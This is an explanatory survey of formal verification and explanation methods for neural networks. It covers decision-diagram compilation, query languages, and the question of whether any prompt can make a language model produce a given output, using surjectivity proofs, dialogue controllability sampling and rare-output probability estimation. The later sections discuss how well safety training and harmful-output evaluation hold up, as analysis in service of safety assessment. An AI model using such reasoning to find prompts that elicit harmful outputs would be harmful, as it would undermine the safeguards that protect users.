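The minimum explanations were the smallest on all nine datasets, and the method was faster than both versions of the deletion algorithm on seven. The method for strong sufficiency, tested on models with every possible pair, was faster on eight datasets but gave the smallest explanations on only four. On HELOC, both versions of the deletion algorithm averaged almost exactly an hour in that test, so a time limit probably cut many runs short, which would have left extra features in their explanations.

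### Turning a network into a decision diagram

Compilation does most of the computation once, before anyone asks a question. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) shows how to translate a network into a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that branches can rejoin. The inputs must be binary, and each neuron must output 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, but the weights can be any real numbers.

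One of their examples is a single neuron with inputs A, B and C that outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

Either A or B is enough when C is 0, but both are necessary when C is 1. The exact weights no longer matter, and a diagram with four tests represents the neuron completely.

| Test | If the value is 1 | If the value is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | go to B (first copy) | go to B (second copy) |
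| B (first copy) | output 1 | go to C |
| B (second copy) | go to C | output 0 |
| C | output 0 | output 1 |

A program counts the inputs that give 1 by working upwards from the last test. Half of the inputs that reach C give 1, so the share is three quarters at the first copy of B, one quarter at the second, and one half at A, which makes 4 of the 8 possible inputs. The program checks whether A = 1 and B = 1 are sufficient by following only those branches, which lead straight to 1. It checks whether an output can occur by looking for any path that ends in that output. Each answer takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

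For a whole network, the program compiles every neuron and then combines the results layer by layer. The compiled form can also be used to calculate how many features must change, on average over all inputs, to change the decision. In Shi and colleagues' case study, two networks trained on the same handwritten digits were both very accurate but differed greatly in this average, a difference that a single verifier query could not have shown.

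The diagram for a single neuron with n inputs can need on the order of 2^(n/2) tests. If the neuron's weights and threshold are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to W, about n × W tests are enough. Shi and colleagues therefore scale the weights and drop the remaining decimals, which allowed them to compile networks with hundreds of features instead of dozens. The diagram then describes the network with the shortened weights, which may classify borderline inputs differently from the original network.

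Combining the neurons can still be slow. In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon measured compilation times for networks with a single hidden layer of ten neurons. The average was 0.02 seconds for 5 inputs, 3.5 seconds for 15 and 45 minutes for 25. If the time kept growing as it did between 15 and 25 inputs, 30 inputs would take most of a day.

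They therefore compile only part of the model. Several small networks run alongside a large one, and the final output is yes if any network, small or large, outputs yes. When a small network outputs yes, its diagram can explain the decision. If the diagram proves that changing an applicant's gender never affects the small network's output, that applicant would get a yes with either gender. A yes from the large network alone has no such guarantee.

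Brassart and Simon report that the small networks covered over 94% of decisions on some benchmarks. The method so far explains only yes-decisions, and the large network can't override a small one. On a diabetes dataset, the small networks accounted for 89% of the yes-decisions but wrongly output yes in 27% of the cases where the correct answer was no. Penalising such errors more heavily in training reduces both the errors and the coverage. With the heaviest penalty, the small networks output no for almost every patient.

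### Languages for writing the questions

Most of these programs answer one fixed kind of question, but a query language lets a user write new kinds without changing the program. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduced one called FOIL, which adds two symbols to the ordinary logic of "for all" and "there exists". Pos(x) means that the model outputs yes for x, and u ⊆ x means that x agrees with u on every feature for which u has a value, so u can be a partial description of an applicant.

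For a bank's loan model, let u specify only "married" and "no children". The formula

∃x (Pos(x) ∧ u ⊆ x)

is true if the model would accept at least one such applicant. Replacing "there exists" with "for all complete applicants" expresses that being married without children is sufficient for a loan. Longer formulas define minimal sufficient explanations, or express that two applicants who differ only in protected features, such as age, get different decisions.

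FOIL can't count inputs, so it can't express SHAP scores. It also can't compare two models, and its features must be binary, although the prototype converts numerical ones. Even short formulas can be hard to evaluate. For decision trees, it is NP-hard to determine whether a partly described applicant's missing details can be filled in so that the applicant is accepted and no single change would reverse the decision. The prototype answered 60 random queries on trees with up to 1,000 leaves in 0.2 seconds on average and 2.5 seconds at most. The loan example in the paper loads a neural network, but these tests covered only decision trees, a simpler kind of model. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) also builds on FOIL for trees.

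FOIL formulas refer only to a model's inputs and outputs. FO(SUM) queries can refer to individual neurons and weights, because the language treats the network as a graph and can add up values over its connections. Without these sums, a formula can't express even the calculation inside one neuron (Grohe 2026, *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*). "For all" in this language covers the network's finitely many neurons, not its infinitely many possible inputs. Even so, Grohe and Van den Bussche (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, prove that such a language can express every query about inputs and outputs that uses only linear constraints, provided that the network is piecewise linear and has a fixed number of hidden layers. Grohe argues that users would understand a model better if they could refine their questions step by step instead of choosing from fixed types of explanation.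 So far this work covers what the languages can express and doesn't provide a practical tool.

VNN-LIB is the input language for competition verifiers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticised the first version because a query could refer to only one network. In version 2.0, a query can also constrain hidden layers, state which kind of numbers the network uses, and include the same network twice. With two copies, an engineer can look for bias across a whole region of inputs. The query gives both copies the same input values except for gender and requires their outputs to differ. If it is unsatisfiable, changing gender alone never changes a decision in that region. Roy and colleagues note that a verifier can speed up such queries by reusing its bounds for one copy on the other.

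The language has no explicit "for all" or "there exists", since every query is a search for inputs that meet all the constraints. Such a search can check whether a given set of features is sufficient, but finding the smallest such set or counting witnesses requires a separate program that sends a series of queries, as the deletion algorithm does. All the benchmarks in the main part of the 2026 competition included a version in the new language, but Ladner and colleagues report that tools still used the old version when the new one contained something they couldn't parse.

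### The price in accuracy

For tables of data, the restrictions may have little effect on accuracy. Refaeli and colleagues report that their models with interactions are much more accurate than purely additive ones. Compared with models that included every pair of features, those that divided the features into small groups were more accurate on three datasets, equally accurate on four and slightly less accurate on two. On data about bicycle rentals, allowing interactions between four features instead of two raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the largest groups grew from four features to six and minimum explanations became much harder to find.

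The evidence for compilation is less favourable. The network has to use binary inputs and thresholds, so the 8 measurements in the diabetes data became 29 yes-or-no features. Brassart and Simon's combined model was right for 73% of cases in that dataset, and some of its errors came from the small networks that made the decisions explainable.

None of these accuracy results involves photographs. An additive model can't compare neighbouring pixels, and using groups of pixels large enough to describe an object would again require exponential computation. The approach is better suited to credit scoring or medical risk, where the inputs are a few dozen named features with limits on their values.

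It also works only if the simpler model makes the decisions. A bank could train an additive model to imitate a larger network it already uses, but a proof about the imitation wouldn't cover the cases where the two disagree. If the bank made its decisions with the additive model instead, it could give a rejected applicant the smallest set of facts that guaranteed the refusal, but it might lose some accuracy by giving up the larger network.

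## Whether any prompt can produce a given output from a language model

Simpler models can replace neural networks for loan decisions but not for writing text, so anyone with a question about a language model has to study the model itself. One such question is whether any prompt makes the model produce a given sentence. As a verification query, it has a region containing all possible prompts and a condition that the output matches the sentence. Verifiers can't answer it for large language models, so researchers have looked for weaker answers from theory and sampling.

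### Why a verifier cannot settle it

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses the scores to choose the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats. Widely used models have billions of parameters, whereas the vision transformers in the 2026 verifier competition had at most 76,000.

Prompts also don't form a region that a verifier can usefully divide. When branch and bound halves the range of a pixel, every value in each half is a possible brightness. A language model instead converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and no text lies between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog". A verifier that allowed all the values in between could still prove that an output never occurs, but its witnesses might not correspond to any text. Checking every prompt is also impossible,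 because a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows more than 10^93 prompts of 20 tokens.

If prompts can have any length, there may be no general method. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that no program can determine, for every idealised transformer encoder, whether there is an input that it accepts. An encoder reads a whole text and, in this case, returns only a yes or no. With fixed-width numbers, as in real computers, the question becomes decidable, but in some settings it is NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME-hard problems have been proven to have no fast general method, while for ordinary ReLU queries this is only widely believed. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that the question is also undecidable for state space models, another kind of sequence model. The proof shows that a general method for answering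 it could also determine whether any given program on a simple abstract computer ever stops.

Many models draw the next token at random according to its probability, and every token has a probability above zero. Without a cut-off for unlikely tokens, any prompt can therefore produce any sentence, so the answer is always yes. The question is then informative only if the model always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding, or if we ask how probable the sentence is.

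### An input for every output

A function is surjective onto a set if every value in the set has at least one input that produces it, so that no preimage is empty. The smoke alarm's function, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), is not surjective onto the real numbers because it never returns a negative number.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, ask which network designs guarantee that every output has an input that produces it, whatever the training data. Some designs have rare exceptions, such as y = wx, which covers every number unless the weight w is exactly 0. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call a design almost always surjective if the exceptional weights have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume among all possible weights, as a line takes up no area in a square. Training is very unlikely to end exactly at such weights. The definition also allows some outputs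 to be unreachable, if the set of them has measure zero too.

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and small networks that process each token separately. Most modern transformers use both with Pre-LayerNorm. This rescales a layer's input x to a limited size, applies the layer f, and adds the result to the original input:

new x = x + f(LN(x)).

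| Building block | Almost always surjective? |
|---|---|
| Two-layer network with ReLU or GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | no |
| Attention | no |
| Either of these with Pre-LayerNorm | yes |
| Retention, a simplified form of attention | yes |

The two-layer network fails for the same reason as the smoke alarm. If all the weights leading to one output are positive, that output has a lower limit. Such weights are not rare.

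Pre-LayerNorm removes the limit because f receives only inputs of limited size and so can add only a limited amount. Suppose the input is a single number, f adds something between −3 and 3, and the target is 10. An input of 7 gives at most 10, and an input of 13 gives at least 10. Since the function is continuous, some input between 7 and 13 gives exactly 10. For longer lists of numbers, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous function from a ball into itself maps some point to itself. They apply it to the function y − f(LN(x)), where y is the target. A point x that this function maps to itself satisfies x + f(LN(x)) = y, so x is an input that produces y.

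A chain of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends to a stack of transformer blocks. This argument takes far less computation than checking whether an arbitrary network is surjective. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that deciding surjectivity is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks with a single output. Such a network is surjective exactly when its output has neither an upper nor a lower limit, and proving such limits is a standard use of verification tools.

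### Why the input need not be a prompt

The theorem guarantees a list of numbers for each position in the text, but a prompt can supply only the embeddings of actual tokens. In the one-number example, any input that leads to 10 lies between 7 and 13, so if the only tokens had the values 0, 5 and 20, none would lead to 10. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that they assume direct control over the embeddings, which users typically don't have.

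A model may be unable to choose some tokens, even if it can produce every final list of numbers. Suppose the list is a single number b, and the model multiplies b by the output values 0, 1 and 2 to score three tokens. The second token never scores higher than both of the others, because the third scores higher when b is positive and the first scores higher when b is negative. Jiang and Haghtalab's argument about greedy decoding therefore covers only tokens that score higher than all others for some final list of numbers.

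Writing more than one token adds another restriction. Each block can change its input only by a limited amount, so the same is true of the whole model. Jiang and Haghtalab consider a model that takes its first output vector as the next input. Its second output vector must lie within a fixed distance of the first, so this two-step process is never surjective. However, this doesn't prove that any sentence is impossible, because a real language model feeds back the embedding of the chosen token, not the output vector.

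The gap is smaller for models with continuous inputs. Some image generators turn random noise into a picture through a fixed series of steps, and the theorem guarantees suitable noise for almost any picture. But the program usually draws the noise at random, and the necessary noise may be too unusual to ever come up. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, for a type of robot controller, almost any series of actions has a series of observations that leads to it. They suggest that a video clip could supply these observations, but the theorem doesn't show that a camera could record them.

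They treat the theorem as further evidence that safety training is not enough of a defence on its own. This evidence is weak for text, because the theorem does not establish whether a suitable prompt exists.

A proof that a prompt exists would not provide a practical way to find it. Jiang and Haghtalab note that a model that isn't surjective may still produce every harmful output and miss only harmless ones.

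### Sampling whole dialogues

Using real prompts avoids the gap between embeddings and text. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a dialogue as a control process. The opening of the conversation is the starting state, the user's later messages are the control inputs, and a program measures each reply, for example by scoring its formality from 0 to 1. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the growing literature that treats dialogue this way.

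The reachable set for one opening contains every measurement that some series of messages can produce after a given number of turns. A model is controllable over a range of outputs if it can reach the whole range from every opening. Nobody can compute these sets exactly for a language model, so Cheng and colleagues draw messages at random from a chosen distribution and record the results. They sort the measurements into N classes and choose a probability p below which they ignore a class. To find all the other classes with a risk of error of at most δ, they need m samples, where

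m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

A class with probability p or more is absent from all m samples with probability at most (1 − p)^m. The probability that at least one of N such classes is absent is therefore at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula for the second term. For 10 classes and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| Smallest probability covered | Samples needed |
|---|---|
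| 5% | 104 |
| 1% | 528 |
| 0.1% | 5,296 |
| One in a million | about 5.3 million |

The number of samples needed depends far more on how rare a class is than on how many classes there are. With 100 classes instead of 10, the figure in the 1% row rises only to 757 samples. In a test on one language model, about 40 samples were enough where the formula required 104.

The formula can be used without any knowledge of the model, but its guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the researchers sampled prompts. A class absent from the sample likely has a probability below p under that distribution, but it may still be easy to produce with a prompt written differently.

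Cheng and colleagues sometimes overstate such results. In an example about toxic language, they conclude after 2,204 samples that a range of scores is "not reachable". With their values (8 classes, p = 0.1% and δ = 5%), the formula requires 5,073 samples. With 2,204, it guarantees only that the risk of error is at most 88%.

### What the models could not reach

The text experiments used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model received a user message requesting a certain property, then automatic feedback on how far off its output was, for up to five turns. The table shows how much of the requested range each model covered when the first message included five worked examples.

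| Request | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | part | all | all |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | less than 80% | less than 80% | 80% |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or odd number | part | all | part |

Without the examples, none of the three models covered the full range of formality. The same outputs thus changed from "uncontrollable" to "controllable" for two models when the researchers reworded the prompt.

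Feedback didn't always help. In one dialogue that requested 96.31% formality, Qwen3-4B's first four replies scored between 99.6% and 99.8%. After each one, the model was told that its answer was too formal, yet its fifth reply repeated the second word for word. Larger Qwen models did better, but even the one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for random scores.

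A missing output can also result from the way the program combines openings. The program is meant to find outputs that the model can reach from at least 90% of openings. With the settings in these experiments, it must sample at least 57 openings, and it keeps only outputs that appear for all of them. An output that appears for 95% of openings would pass this test only about 5% of the time. The procedure can therefore wrongly remove an output, although Cheng and colleagues state that it never does. In their own example, each of four outputs is reachable from exactly three of four openings. All four outputs meet a 75% target, but a program that samples every opening would remove them all. Such removals may explain why SmolLM3-3B counted as not fully controllable even though it usually gave an even or odd number correctly.

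The word-length figures are even weaker evidence. A tolerance of 0.1 letters divides the range into 80 classes. If requests were spread evenly across these classes, a perfect model would still produce each one only 1.25% of the time, below the 5% that the guarantee covers.

Among image generators, FLUX-s was the best at drawing a requested number of objects between 0 and 20, with a median error of about 3.5. The generators tended to put objects in the centre whatever position the prompt specified. For colour saturation, the paper's main text reports that the models are not controllable, while its detailed results show that two of them reached every level. Both findings can be true because the correlation between the requested level and the result was below 0.1 for those two models, so a user could not choose which level they got.

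### Outputs too rare to sample

Rare outputs matter because a service that answers a billion prompts a day would produce a one-in-a-million output about a thousand times a day. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate such probabilities from few samples, specifically how often a particular token would have the highest score as the next one. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Python code and Spanish text.

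To get reliable answers for comparison, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion strings per source. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and limited each method to 65,536 model runs. In that many runs, ordinary sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once.

Importance sampling takes more samples where the output is more likely, then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. For the smoke alarm with a threshold of 0.99, we could sample only the corner where both readings exceed 0.9, which covers 1% of the square and contains every input that sets off the alarm. About 0.5% of the samples there set off the alarm, and multiplying by 1% gives the correct share for the whole square, 0.005%. In 5,000 samples we would expect 25 alarms, compared with 0.25 if we sampled the whole square, but we have to find the right corner first.

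The alternative, activation extrapolation, needs no example of the rare output. Wu and Hilton record the numbers inside the model just before it computes its scores, split each record into two parts and combine every first part with every second part. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial records from 65,536 real ones. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. If the smoke alarm's second reading were always 1 minus the first, the sum would always be 1 and the original alarm would never sound. Mixing readings from different moments would still predict an alarm 12.5% of the time.

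In 2024, importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising because a search for inputs can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. No feasible search finds an input that produces a chosen output, yet treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability.

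*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested the same models again and found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. The earlier comparison had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The paper's own method starts with a population of internal records, discards those in which the target token is furthest from being the model's output, replaces them with altered copies of the rest, and repeats. If half survive each round, reaching the target after 20 rounds implies a probability of about one in a million.

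The altered records follow a fitted distribution and may not correspond to any text, so a poor fit distorts the estimate. The new method was less biased than extrapolation, which tended to overestimate, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Extrapolation scored better under that rule. When the penalties were roughly equal, the new method scored better on two of the three models and tied on the third.

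Other work since 2024 addresses a different question. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues (2026) that fixes one prompt and estimates how often repeated sampling gives a harmful reply. They also describe work by Wu and colleagues (2026) that uses no samples, but so far applies only to wide networks with random weights. The benchmark still covers single tokens from very small models. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could simply filter out a single unwanted token, and that the more worrying behaviours extend over long outputs.

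### Three meanings of "no"

Suppose someone reports that a model never produces a certain sentence. The strength of that claim depends on how they reached it.

| Basis for "no" | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | every prompt in the stated region | prompts outside the region |
| Sample bound | a probability of p or more under the sampled distribution, with a stated risk of error | rarer outputs and prompts from other distributions |
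| Unsuccessful search | only the prompts that the search tried | every other prompt |

If a million independent random prompts all fail to produce a given sentence, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a prompt from the same distribution producing it is below about three in a million. A program that keeps adjusting its guesses may be much more likely to find a prompt that works, but if it fails, its failure doesn't establish a limit of this kind, however many prompts it tried.

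Finding a prompt in the region that produces the output also affects the three claims differently. It refutes a proof, so either the proof or the model of the network behind it must contain an error. It is compatible with a sample bound, because an output with a probability of one in a billion still has inputs that lead to it. It shows only that an unsuccessful search stopped too early or covered the wrong prompts.
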